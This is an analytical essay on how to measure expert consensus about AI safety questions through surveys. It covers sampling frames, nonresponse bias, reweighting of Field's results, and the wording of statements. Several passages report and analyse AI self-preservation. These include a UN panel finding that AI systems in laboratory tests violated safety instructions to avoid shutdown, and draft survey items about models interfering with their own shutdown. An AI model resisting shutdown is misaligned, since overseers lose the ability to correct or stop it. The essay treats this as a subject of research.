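# Measuring expert consensus on unsettled AI safety questions with graded surveys

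## What it means for a question about AI risk to be settled

Researchers use expert surveys on AI risk to learn what people who work on artificial intelligence believe about the harm AI systems may do, and how far they agree. The subjects range from faults in present products to existential risk, which means human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. Each question or statement in a survey is called an item. Many items have a graded scale, which offers ordered steps instead of yes or no. The most common is the Likert scale, which has five or seven steps from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Some surveys instead ask for a credence, the probability that a person gives to a claim.

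Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with a background in machine learning and asked them to rate nine statements on a five-point Likert scale. One statement was: "Self-preservation and control drives will spontaneously emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs." Of those who rated it, 51 percent agreed or strongly agreed. The mean answer was 3.39, where 3 is neutral, with a standard deviation of 1.03. Safety researchers averaged 3.71, academics 3.35 and people in industry 3.36. Field counts this among the survey's points of consensus, although only a bare majority agreed and the mean was less than half a point above neutral. Consensus, defined as a stated degree of agreement within a stated group, can be that weak, and it does not by itself mean that the group is right. Whether the question is settled is a separate issue that depends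 on what "settled" means.

### Agreement, evidence and stability

People call a question settled when experts agree on it, when the evidence is strong, or when the answer is unlikely to change. Common definitions combine these criteria. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) defines scientific consensus as general agreement among experts that rests on rigorous evidence accumulated over time, and rigorous evidence as information from transparent, replicable and sound methods. This is a reasonable ideal, but a survey measures only the agreement, and experts can agree even when the evidence is weak or the answer is likely to change.

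In *Should we really believe scientific facts will last forever*, Vickers gives the example of nineteenth-century scientists who thought that the shape of a skull could reveal a person's mental strengths and weaknesses. That view has since been overturned, and the scientists' agreement did not make up for their weak evidence.

Evidence can also be strong before experts broadly agree. Suppose a dozen laboratories have shown, in replicated experiments, that a certain training method makes models resist shutdown, and everyone in that subfield accepts the result. A broader survey of machine-learning authors might still find them evenly divided, because most have never read the experiments. Field's data contain a hint of this pattern. Among respondents who knew "scalable oversight" well or fairly well (the term covers methods for keeping control of systems as they become more capable than humans),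 15 percent agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41 percent of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk comes from unfamiliarity with the research. The correlation is compatible with that explanation, but it could also arise because people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about it.

Stability is a separate matter, because even a careful and undisputed measurement of what this year's models do may be out of date when the next model appears. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) says that in such a fast-moving field, "any snapshot requires a commitment to revision". What a given model did in March is still true in October, so an author can guard against changes in the world by including the date and the model's name in the claim, though this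 doesn't help if the experiment turns out to be flawed. Not every change is a reversal, either. Physicists now regard Newton's dynamics as strictly false, yet engineers still use it for bridges and satellites, and General Relativity explains where it fails.

In *What is future-proof science?*, the philosopher Vickers (2022) argues that a claim will last as long as science does if at least 95 percent of the relevant community would call it a scientific fact, and that community is large, international and diverse. He says no claim that met this standard has ever been overturned. He relies on agreement, according to *Second level evidence for future-proof science*, because the direct evidence is too vast and specialised for any single scientist to master. *Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion* (Vickers, Adamo and colleagues) describes a later test of a worldwide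 survey, which used the statement that science has put the viral cause of COVID-19 "beyond reasonable doubt". The standard is useful for recognising closed questions but has little use for open ones, because 51 percent and 90 percent agreement both fail it. It is also vague about how much diversity is enough.

### Which questions evidence can settle

Questions about AI safety differ in what it would take to settle them. Some are empirical questions about present systems, and some are forecasting questions about whether something will happen by a certain time. Others are conditional questions about how a certain kind of future system would behave if it existed. The rest are value questions about what matters or what people ought to do.

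| Kind of question | Example | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical claim about present systems | In laboratory tests, AI systems have broken safety instructions to avoid shutdown | Repeated experiments on named systems |
| Forecast | By 2035, AI will do better research than the best human scientists (invented example) | The arrival of the date, if the terms are clear |
| Conditional claim about future systems | Self-preservation drives will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | Tests on such systems, once they exist and people agree that they qualify |
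| Value judgement | Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | No experiment alone; evidence bears on the facts behind it |

Real survey items often fit more than one row. Field's statement that "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about" combines a forecast with a value judgement. The survey defined AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Two people who both expect AGI in forty years could disagree about whether that is close enough to worry about now, and the 42 percent who agreed with the statement did not say which part of it led them to agree. Other items are easier to settle as true than as false. A single success would show that "Existing ML paradigms can produce AGI" is true, but a long run of failures would not show that it is false, because a later attempt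 might succeed.

Value judgements can attract more agreement than any other kind of statement. Seventy-seven percent of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, the highest figure for any of Field's nine statements. Evidence cannot settle a value question the way it settles a question of measurement, but it can change people's minds by changing the facts they reason from. For example, someone who learned that catastrophe was practically impossible would have little reason left to be concerned.

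The self-preservation statement belongs with the conditional claims. Although the word "will" makes it look like a forecast, it gives no date and applies only to "sufficiently advanced" systems. Part of the case for it is the idea of instrumental convergence, which holds that intelligent agents tend to pursue certain subgoals, such as staying in operation, because those subgoals help with almost any goal. There is now also evidence from actual systems. The United Nations panel states that AI systems in laboratory settings have violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

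That finding makes the statement more credible but does not settle it. The behaviour may be partly due to how the experimenters set up the test, which would put "spontaneously" in doubt. A system may also avoid shutdown to finish one task without having a lasting drive. And if a future system showed no such tendency, believers could reply that it was not advanced enough. Until someone defines what counts as a drive and what counts as sufficiently advanced, evidence can make people more or less confident in the statement but cannot settle it. The statement therefore scores low on every aspect of settledness, since agreement in Field's sample was slight, the evidence is indirect, and new systems that could change the answer keep arriving.

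### When agreement is evidence of truth

When the evidence on a question is indirect, expert opinion that leans one way may itself count as evidence, depending on how the experts came to hold it.

The classic argument for trusting a majority comes from the jury theorem of Condorcet, the eighteenth-century French mathematician. Suppose each member of a group has the same chance p of judging a yes-or-no question correctly, independently of the others. In a group of three, the majority is right when all three or exactly two are right, which has probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p). If p is 0.6, for example, this is 0.648, which is better than one person alone. With 101 people it is about 0.98. But if p is 0.4, the majority of 101 is right only about 2 times in 100. And if p is 0.6 but 100 of the 101 copy the remaining member, the vote is unanimous and still has only a 0.6 chance of being right.

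The theorem requires competence and independence. Miller reports in *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent* that it is unclear which real cases meet those conditions or how anyone would judge that they do. The difficulty is acute for conditional claims about future AI, because nobody has a record of being right about systems that do not exist, and a record of building current ones may not carry over.

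Independence also needs to be defined more carefully than it is in the theorem. The philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed that one expert's agreement with another adds weight only to the extent that she would be more likely to agree if the claim were true than if it were false. A guru's followers would agree either way, so their agreement adds nothing. Researchers who took their view from the same few essays could be in a similar position. Miller, in *When is consensus knowledge based?*, accepts the intuition but thinks complete causal independence is the wrong requirement. Scientists divide up the work, rely on each other's results and argue, which makes their views less independent but often better. By Goldman's account, an expert who thinks critically about a claim is partly independent of the person she heard it from.

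The philosopher Helen Longino holds that a community's agreement counts as knowledge when there are public venues for criticism, members respond to that criticism, they share publicly recognised standards, and only ability and relevant expertise decide who may take part. Critics cited in Miller's review of the debate reply that a group of creationists with their own peer-reviewed journal could pass this test on a generous reading, and that norms of criticism do not guarantee that anyone actually criticises. Good procedure therefore helps, but the agreement must also be supported by evidence.

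Miller proposes treating consensus as a fact that needs explaining. Experts may agree because they share knowledge, but they may also agree by luck, because a bias or misleading evidence pushes them all the same way, or because they have decided to present a united front. A well-known example of a united front is the US National Academy of Sciences' 1956 consensus report on the biological effects of atomic radiation. The leading geneticists who drafted it hid major disagreements among themselves about safe doses because they feared that physicists would otherwise take over the subject and doubted that the public could cope with uncertainty.

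To rule out the rivals, Miller sets three conditions, each of which a community can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Social calibration: the parties mean the same thing by their terms and share standards of evidence.
- Apparent consilience of evidence: several different lines of evidence seem to point to the same conclusion.
- Social diversity: the agreement spans people with different interests, backgrounds and commitments.

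He illustrates the need for diversity with an imagined consensus that passive smoking does not cause lung cancer, supported by epidemiological, animal and cell studies that were all funded by tobacco companies. The philosopher Jacob Stegenga holds that diversity is not necessary in principle, because more rigorous methods of assessing evidence can do the same job. The dispute matters less to an outsider than it seems to, since funding and affiliation are often easier to check than the quality of an assessment.

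Social calibration is the hardest condition for a survey to meet. The sociologist Steve Fuller's model of an "accidental" consensus is agreement among randomly surveyed people. Each person answers for her own reasons, perhaps with her own understanding of the question, and a change of wording can change the result. Miller agrees that accidental consensus is no sign of knowledge, but he requires less than Fuller does for a consensus to count as more than accidental. For Miller, it is enough that physicists who disagree about what quantum mechanics means share its mathematics. AI safety has no comparable shared formalism for "drives". In Field's survey, 63 percent of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. The 51 percent who agreed with the self-preservation statement may include some who pictured a conscious machine that fears death and others who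 pictured a chatbot that protects its current task.

### A consensus process at NeurIPS, and the objection that the field is too divided

Experts who meet and argue can discover such misunderstandings, which is one reason to want more than a poll. In 2025, Bommasani proposed that NeurIPS should lead the formation of scientific consensus on AI policy. He describes it as the largest established AI research conference, with over 16,000 people attending in person in 2024. He saw many processes that generate evidence and a few that synthesise it, but none that builds consensus. He wants a process that is legitimate, meaning that the participants are scientists and other scientists can easily join, and credible, meaning that it rests on evidence and is free from outside coercion. He concedes that the conference has close ties to the AI industry, including industry funding, but thinks that rules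 on conflicts of interest can manage the problem. Miller's tobacco example suggests that managing it is very important.

The model for reaching consensus is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science. Its authors meet repeatedly to seek reasoned agreement rather than vote. When they can't agree, they record the dissent and express the uncertainty in standard terms tied to likelihood scales. For NeurIPS, Bommasani suggests low-effort trials: a standing working group, a track for papers that try to build consensus, and public debates with opinion surveys before and after the conference.

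He also responds to the objection that AI researchers disagree too much for any of this to work. He accepts that they disagree widely, with some experts claiming that AI will replace human labour entirely by 2027 and others considering it an important but normal technology. But he points out that climate scientists also disagreed vehemently before sustained effort brought them together. He adds that opponents can still find common ground, such as better measurement tools, and can agree on procedures for reducing uncertainty even when they cannot agree on the answer. As an example, he cites people who dispute how much risk openly released AI adds to what already exists, but agree that its risks should be judged by that added risk.

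The climate precedent shows that experts need not stay divided, but climate scientists were studying a system they could observe. The other replies are stronger, but they change what the consensus is about. Researchers might well agree on which experiment would provide evidence about self-preservation drives and remain as divided as before on whether the drives will emerge. Bommasani's own examples, the choice of evaluations and the design of regulatory thresholds, are practical questions of this kind. He also repeats a criticism of the IPCC, that a body seeking consensus tends to favour expected outcomes and play down extreme ones. This criticism applies more strongly to AI, because extreme risks are where AI experts disagree most.

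Bommasani wrote before the United Nations had formed its own scientific panel on AI, whose mandate is to document both consensus and disagreement. The panel's forty members published their preliminary report in July 2026, and the United Nations (2026) expects a first comprehensive report in 2027. The preliminary report represents a "broad consensus" among the members, who did not each have to endorse every point. This fits Miller's account of group belief, in which members let a claim stand as the group's position whether or not each of them privately believes it. Readers therefore cannot infer from the panel's sentence about shutdown what any one member thinks of it or how confident that member is, which a survey would measure by asking each member individually.

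## Choosing whom to ask and accounting for those who do not answer

Survey organisers first choose a target population, such as everyone who does research on AI. They then need a sampling frame, the list from which they draw the people they invite. Only some of those invited answer, and the organisers may discard some of the answers. A published percentage describes only the people whose answers were kept, but readers usually want to apply it to the whole target population.

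### Four groups of experts

Surveys usually ask researchers who have published machine-learning papers, partly because their names and addresses are public. AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, surveyed them in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to the *FAQ* on its methods. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) argues that these researchers can make educated guesses about the technology's future because they know it and how it has developed. It also concedes that they are experts in AI research, not in forecasting.

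O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, also surveyed authors, but did so because they think a few powerful voices dominate public debate about AI and wanted to know whether those voices represent the field. The same team wrote Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, which says the answers are valuable as evidence of the perceptions of people who steer the technology, not as predictions.

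Surveys of published authors differ in whom they count. AI Impacts invited people who had published at one of five leading conferences or in one journal. O'Donovan and colleagues found no existing list of AI researchers, so they built one from arXiv, a website where researchers post papers without waiting for peer review. Their list drew on 43,325 papers in four subject categories and contained 165,226 authors. They chose arXiv because researchers in companies and the public sector also use it, yet 77 percent of their respondents worked in universities or research organisations. The list also includes scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it. Thirty-two respondents said that their job did not involve AI.

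Location also matters. The questionnaire was only in English, and 8 percent of those who named a country worked in China, compared with 25 percent in the United States. In three survey rounds, Grace and colleagues found that researchers with a first degree from Asia expected machines to outperform humans at every task significantly sooner than those with a first degree from North America. A survey that reaches too few researchers in Asia could therefore produce a later forecast than the field as a whole would give.

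Safety specialists are a much smaller group. Field argues that skill in building AI does not make someone an expert in its safety, and quotes the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who compares AI developers and safety experts to software developers and cybersecurity experts. Specialists are the most likely to have read the arguments and experiments relevant to the self-preservation statement. But people often take up safety work because they already think AI is dangerous, so their agreement partly reflects who chose to join the field.

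There is no public register of safety specialists, so organisers tend to rely on personal networks. *Predict responses to the "existential risk from AI" survey* (Bensinger, 2021) describes a short questionnaire that Bensinger sent to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI issues, 44 of whom responded. He worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its pessimism about advanced AI. In *Existential risk from AI survey results*, he considers whether knowing who had sent the survey influenced people's answers. That knowledge could also have influenced who replied.

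Staff at the leading AI companies know about systems and plans that outsiders don't. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers, some from these companies, in August and September 2025. Interviews can reveal people's reasons, but 25 hand-picked people are not a sound basis for estimating what percentage of company staff hold a view. Employees also have money at stake, and O'Donovan and colleagues advise scepticism towards anyone with a financial or political interest in the technology they are assessing. The same advice could apply to safety researchers whose grants depend on the risk being taken seriously.

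The last group is leaders invited to an event or panel. They direct funding and set research agendas, so their opinions help predict what organisations will do, even if those opinions are wrong.

### A survey of invited leaders

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small event for leaders in work on existential risk, surveyed the people due to attend. Fifty-nine let the organisers publish their answers. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25 percent, and individual answers ranged from 5 to 95 percent. Seventy-three percent wanted more resources to go towards preventing people from using AI to seize power.

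One critic objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they agreed with a certain cluster of views, given them memos by prominent proponents of those views, then polled them and presented the result as the opinion of leaders in the field. The critic said several of the memos argued for more work on AI-enabled takeovers by humans, and guessed that this cluster accounts for about 30 percent of thinking on existential risk and AI safety.

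The organiser who ran the survey accepted that an event about existential risk selects for such views, but doubted that the memos had much influence. The organisers had at first highlighted some memos, but soon ranked them by attendees' votes. Many attendees would have already thought about these questions, and many had probably answered before they read the memos or saw the full agenda. The organiser did not have complete data on this.

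A second critic thought the reply missed the point about selection, because several groups worry about existential risk and disagree with one another, including campaigners for a pause in AI development and academic machine-learning researchers. This critic proposed checking whether the organisers had invited the strongest opponents of the consensus view from each group, and guessed that the summit would do moderately well by this test.

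If the organisers know when each person answered, they could test the priming objection by comparing answers from before and after the memos became available. If the early answers favoured work on takeovers by humans just as strongly, the memos cannot be the explanation. No such analysis can fix the selection problem, because people who were never invited gave no answers. Selection may also make the group look more united than the field is. Half of the respondents gave a date between 2031 and 2036 for an even chance of AGI, but someone who expects AGI in 2100 has little reason to become a leader in this community. The results are best read as the priorities of one influential network in early 2026.

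### Specialists or the wider field

The choice of group can change the answer more than any detail of the questionnaire. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which Karger and colleagues asked several groups how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The median was 0.38 percent among 88 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 3 percent among AI experts, and 4.75 percent among 15 specialists in existential risk.

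Field would draw a different lesson from such a gap than O'Donovan and colleagues would. In Field's view, a broad sample mixes informed judgements with the reactions of people who have never encountered the main arguments. O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking researchers for probabilities of catastrophe treats them as having privileged access to the truth and hides the uncertainty and diversity within their field. They add that, according to the sociology of technology, people closest to a technology tend to be more uncertain about it than people one step removed.

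That last argument depends on what "close" means. An engineer who trains language models every day is closer to present systems than a safety theorist is, but may have spent less time on how future systems could acquire goals. How much extra weight the specialists deserve also depends on whether reading the arguments made them worried or people who were already worried sought them out. We can't tell which from Field's correlations.

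Whom to ask depends on the item. Whether sufficiently advanced AI will develop self-preservation drives is a technical question, so the organisers should include people who have run or reproduced experiments on shutdown avoidance. Whether researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks is partly a question of values, on which specialists have no special authority. If a questionnaire has both kinds of item, the organisers can invite several groups, define them before any answers arrive and report each group separately. A broad sample also comes closer to the large, international and diverse community that Vickers requires for a question to count as settled.

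### Sampling facts for the main surveys

| Survey | Sampling frame | Invited | Answered | Field dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Authors at NeurIPS or ICML in 2018 | 2,652 | 524 | 2019 |
| Bensinger | People working on long-term AI issues | About 117 | 44 | 2021 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2022 round | Recent authors at NeurIPS or ICML | About 4,300 (calculated from the 17 percent response rate) | 738 | 12 June to 3 August 2022 |
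| Michael and colleagues | Authors at computational linguistics conferences | 6,323 (target population) | 327 | 2022 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 round | Recent authors at five conferences and in one journal | About 20,000 | 2,778 | 5 to 24 October 2023 |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | Authors of AI papers on arXiv, January 2020 to February 2024 | 99,516 | 7,595 started; 4,260 analysed | 20 June to 22 July 2024 |
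| Field | Mostly NeurIPS authors, plus PhD students, LinkedIn contacts and fellows of a safety programme | 1,090 | 111 | Not reported |
| Summit on Existential Security | Summit attendees | – | 59 | February 2026 |

NeurIPS and ICML are two of the largest machine-learning conferences. The details of the surveys by Zhang and Michael come from Grace and colleagues. O'Donovan and colleagues describe three other surveys. Bao and colleagues surveyed 2,352 AI scientists, the Pew Research Center surveyed 1,013 people it called AI experts, and the third survey covered 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI).

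Only the summit survey was certainly conducted in 2025 or later. Field's paper appeared in 2025 but does not give the dates of his survey, so readers cannot tell which models his respondents had seen when they rated the self-preservation statement. This is a weakness because opinion on AI can change within a year.

### What a low response rate leaves open

O'Donovan and colleagues chose 99,516 authors at random from their list and sent each an invitation and two reminders, without offering payment. Of these, 7,595 started the questionnaire and 5,318 completed it. The team analysed only the 4,260 completed questionnaires from people who had given consent on the opening form.

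The paper gives a response rate of 7.6 percent (7,595 divided by 99,516), which counts everyone who started the questionnaire. The rate is 5.3 percent if only completed questionnaires count, and 4.3 percent if only the analysed ones do. The convention the paper cites allows partly completed questionnaires to count, so 7.6 percent is not an error, but 4.3 percent is the relevant figure for judging the published results.

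Response rates from different surveys may therefore not be comparable. Grace and colleagues report a response rate of 15 percent for 2023, and 95 percent of their respondents finished. Their rate for finished questionnaires is thus about 14 percent, compared with 5.3 percent for O'Donovan's team. Their 2,778 respondents would be 15 percent of about 18,500 people, but the paper describes a mailing to more than 20,000. The percentage may leave out addresses that did not work.

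A low response rate is a problem because of nonresponse bias, the error that arises when those who answer differ in opinion from those who do not. Its largest possible size is easy to calculate. Let r be the share of invited people whose answers the team analysed, p the share of those people who agree with a statement, and q the share who would agree among everyone else. The share among all invited people is then

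rp + (1 − r)q.

For O'Donovan's survey r is 0.043. Suppose 50 percent of the analysed respondents agreed with some statement (an invented figure). Nobody knows q for the other 95,256 people. If none of them agree, the share among all invited people is 2.1 percent. If all agree, it is 97.9 percent. The worst-case bounds are 95.7 percentage points apart for every percentage in the paper.

The usual margin of error is much narrower than the worst-case bounds, at about 1.5 percentage points either way for 4,260 randomly chosen people. But it covers only chance variation in who is selected, and is calculated as if everyone selected had answered. Inviting ten times as many people would shrink the margin of error, but the worst-case bounds would not change unless a larger proportion answered.

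The same calculation applies to the 51 percent of Field's respondents who agreed that self-preservation drives will emerge. With 111 answers from 1,090 invitations, the share among everyone he invited could be anywhere from 5 to 95 percent. This range is approximate because, as Field notes, he can work out an exact response rate only for people who heard of the survey by email.

A more realistic calculation than assuming that every nonrespondent disagrees uses how much more likely one side is to respond than the other. If people who agree are k times as likely to respond as people who disagree, the odds of agreement among respondents are k times the odds among everyone invited. Field's 51 percent corresponds to odds of 1.04. If k were 1.5 (an invented value), the true odds would be 0.69, which is 41 percent agreement. If people who disagree were instead 1.5 times as likely to respond, the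 true figure would be 61 percent. A modest difference in response rates could therefore mean that Field's slim majority is really a minority or a comfortable majority.

At least one person is documented as refusing a survey because of his opinion. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, was among the roughly 20,000 people invited to AI Impacts' 2023 survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that he read the questions and declined because he thought many of them came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". If many sceptics did the same, the survey would overstate concern. We cannot tell from one refusal how many others there were, and some worried researchers may have declined for reasons of their own.

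Grace and colleagues tried to prevent this. They paid participants, which they found increased participation, and limited what people could learn about the content before deciding whether to take part. They also found similar response rates across most of the groups they compared. Only 7.6 percent of respondents said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive, and 10.3 percent about its effects on society, so committed enthusiasts and campaigners can't have made up most of the sample.

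These checks make a large bias less likely but do not rule out a moderate one, because response rates can be equal across countries and career stages even if sceptics in each group are less likely to answer. The paper reports that respondents who had thought more about AI risks gave higher probabilities to extremely bad outcomes. If such people were also more willing to answer, the average would rise even though they remained a minority.

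A better check is to go back to people who did not answer. The organisers could choose 300 of them at random, offer a larger payment and ask only two or three of the original questions. Suppose, for illustration, that 200 replied. Ignoring sampling error, the unknown part of O'Donovan's population would fall from 96 percent to about 32 percent, because those replies would represent two-thirds of the people who had not answered. That would narrow the bounds far more than sending the full questionnaire to another 100,000 people.

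### Reweighting Field's survey

Even if nonresponse caused no bias, a survey's average would depend on the share of respondents from each profession. About two-thirds of Field's respondents were academics, 16 percent worked in industry and 9 percent were safety researchers, so his overall means mostly reflect academics' views. He also publishes means for each profession, so readers can calculate a weighted average for a different mix.

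With equal weights, the mean for "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated" is (1.57 + 3.27 + 3.57) ÷ 3, or 2.80. The table gives results for this statement and four others, all with shortened wording, on the same five-point scale.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry | Published mean | Equal-weight mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 | 3.13 | 2.80 |
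| We can always turn AIs off | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 | 2.76 | 2.31 |
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 | 2.98 | 2.66 |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 | 3.06 | 3.05 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 | 3.39 | 3.47 |

The new weights change the mean response to the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated from slight agreement to slight disagreement. The mean for the self-preservation statement changes by only 0.08 because the three professions gave similar answers. The mean for the statement about tools also barely changes, even though the groups disagree. Giving more weight to safety researchers lowers it, and giving more weight to industry raises it by almost as much, so a stable mean is not enough to show that groups agree.

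Equal weighting gives each of the three professions the same influence on the mean, regardless of its size. Someone who wants the average opinion of individual researchers needs weights that match the size of each profession. If safety researchers made up 1 percent of the field, academics 81 percent and industry 18 percent (invented shares), the mean would be 3.31 for "overstated" and 3.36 for self-preservation. The choice of weights greatly affects the result on catastrophic risks but barely changes the result on self-preservation drives.

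Weights also cannot correct for nonresponse within a profession. If the academics who answered Field were unusually worried about AI, counting them more or less heavily would not reveal what the other academics think.

### How many people the group means rest on

Giving safety researchers a third of the total weight makes sense only if there are enough of them. Field does not state how many people in each group rated the statements, but we can estimate the numbers fairly well from his published figures.

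Answers on a five-point scale are whole numbers, so the mean for a group of n people must be a whole number divided by n. The safety researchers' nine means are 1.86, 4.29, 3.57, 2.57, 1.57, 1.29, 3.71, 2.14 and 4.71. After rounding, all nine are multiples of one seventh (for example, 1.86 is 13 ÷ 7 and 4.29 is 30 ÷ 7), which suggests that about seven people answered. Fourteen is possible, but then the answers to each of the nine questions would have to add up to an even number, which is very unlikely. By the same reasoning, the industry means fit 14 people and the academic means fit 55.

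There is another discrepancy in the professional shares. Field reports 66.3 percent academics, 16.3 percent industry, 9.3 percent safety researchers and 8.1 percent others, and labels the chart as covering all 111 respondents. Nine people out of 111 would be 8.1 percent, but no whole number out of 111 gives any of the other three shares. The only total up to 111 that fits all four shares is 86, made up of 57, 14, 8 and 7 people. Some respondents probably left the survey before reaching the question about their job, since Field says only 87 of the 111 continued into its final third. In that case, one safety researcher and two academics may have stated their profession without rating the statements.

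These are inferences from rounded numbers, and only the original data could confirm them. If they are right, weighting the three groups equally makes each safety researcher count as much as almost eight academics. The average from the 76 people in those groups would then be about as precise as one from 39 people weighted equally.

The small numbers matter most for comparisons between professions. The standard deviation of answers to the self-preservation statement was 1.03, so the mean of seven answers has a standard error of about 1.03 ÷ √7, or 0.39. Safety researchers scored 0.36 higher than academics on this statement, which is less than one standard error and could easily be chance. On whether catastrophic risks are overstated, the difference was 1.70, more than three times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge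 ERA:AI fellowship, where Field carried out the survey, so their low score on that statement may reflect the fellowship's outlook as much as the profession's.

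## Wording a dispute as a statement that can be graded

Readers learn little from a percentage if respondents understood the statement in different ways, even if the sample was well chosen. To reduce that risk, the organisers collect the objections people actually make, turn each into a single claim, specify its details, and test the wording on a few people before sending out the survey.

### From objections to statements

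Field took his statements from interviews by the researcher Vael Gates, who in 2022 presented around 100 AI experts with the standard arguments for existential risk and asked what they thought. Field transcribed 42 of the interviews and used Claude, a large language model, to extract the main objections and counterarguments. He then rewrote the top nine objections as statements, some favourable to AI safety work and some unfavourable.

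Starting from interviews makes it less likely that organisers will write weak versions of views they don't share. But Gates's interviewees were responding to one set of arguments before ChatGPT was released, so the interviews could not include newer objections. Organisers today would need fresh interviews, including some with people who think existential risk is not worth discussing. If a language model extracts the objections, someone should compare its output with a few transcripts, because a model can merge two objections that differ in an important way.

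Spoken objections often contain several claims. Someone might say, "It's only a program, it doesn't want anything, and we could always pull the plug" (an invented example). Field rightly uses separate statements for whether future AIs will have goals and whether people can always turn them off, because a person can believe either one without the other. But his statement "Safety work often slows important progress and wastes time" combines two claims, so respondents who think safety work slows progress but is worth the delay have no good answer.

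A statement that can be graded needs to specify the system, the time span, the conditions and the threshold. Two items from the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues show why these details matter. The median respondent thought it unlikely that users would be able to know the true reasons for the choices of "typical" leading AI systems in 2028. For "at least some" leading systems in 2043, the median respondent saw an even chance that people could trust them to explain their actions accurately. The second item allows fifteen more years and requires only some systems to succeed, so we can't tell how much each change contributed to the higher estimate.

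Precise items take longer to read. CaML is a research group that runs short online polls on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). It put its definitions in footnotes and asked people to assume that most claims about the future covered roughly the next two years. One reader still felt unable to answer because his responses could range from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" depending on the definitions. For the statement that benchmarks will become useless, he wanted to know what share of benchmarks it covered and how useless they had to be. He suggested making each item precise enough for Metaculus, a forecasting website. The organiser replied that extra clarification might make the polls less accessible. Another participant had changed an answer considerably after learning from a comment what the item was supposed to mean.

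The Metaculus standard suits forecasts, but claims about systems that may never exist cannot always meet it. A more modest test is whether respondents agree on what would make the statement true. Organisers can ask roughly a dozen people from the target group to grade the statement, restate it in their own words, and describe one system that would make it true and one that would make it false. AI Impacts uses a similar method, asking test respondents to explain aloud, as they take the survey, what they think the questions mean and how they reach their answers. If two people agree with the statement but describe incompatible systems, the organisers should rewrite it and test the new draft on different people, because the first group already knows what the organisers meant.

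### Rewriting the self-preservation statement

Field's statement reads: "Self-preservation and control drives will spontaneously emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs." It combines two claims, since a system might resist shutdown without trying to control anything else. Organisers could ask about control in a separate item, so the versions below cover only self-preservation.

A footnote in CaML suggests a definition of "drives". It distinguishes role-playing, in which a model enacts a persona suggested by the test or misunderstands the task, from stable goals that would persist across contexts. Only the stable goals would count as drives.

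"Spontaneously" has at least three plausible meanings:

- Nobody deliberately trained the system to protect itself.
- Nothing in its present situation encourages it to do so, such as an order to finish a task at any cost.
- The tendency would arise even if the system had never learned from human writing, which is full of characters who do not want to die.

Suppose a model resists shutdown because it learned that attitude from novels. Its behaviour is spontaneous in the first sense but not in the third. Two researchers who agree completely about the model could still give opposite answers if they used different senses of the word.

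"Sufficiently advanced" is vaguer still, because some respondents may think of next year's chatbots and others of a machine far more capable than all of humanity. "Will" leaves unclear whether the drives must appear in every such system, most of them or at least one.

The following versions are invented for illustration.

| Version | Statement | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Present systems | In a published test that a second group has repeated, at least one AI model on sale in 2026 interfered with its own shutdown in at least 10 percent of runs, although the testers had told it to allow shutdown. | Future systems, and the difference between a drive and a single behaviour |
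| Dated forecast | By the end of 2030, at least one of the ten most capable AI models on sale will interfere with its own shutdown in at least 10 percent of runs on each of five unrelated tasks, although nobody trained or told it to protect itself. | Systems built after 2030, models that companies keep to themselves, and drives that a system hides during tests |
| Conditional claim | If developers build an AI that is better at scientific research than the best human scientists, and do not train it to protect itself, it will try to prevent its own shutdown in most of the settings where it works. | A deadline for checking the answer, and any claim about less capable systems |

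Anyone can check the version about present systems by reading the published tests, so a survey about it would mostly measure who has read them. A researcher who accepts Field's statement might still reject the dated forecast because she expects developers to train the tendency away before 2030, which is an opinion about developers and not about what AI systems naturally do. The 10 percent threshold is also arbitrary, since one run in a thousand could be alarming in a system that millions of people use.

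The conditional version is closest to the original and uses Field's definition of AGI as its threshold. It is the best choice for measuring the theoretical disagreement. Adding the dated forecast would show whether people who accept the theory expect evidence for it soon, and would give later researchers a prediction to check.

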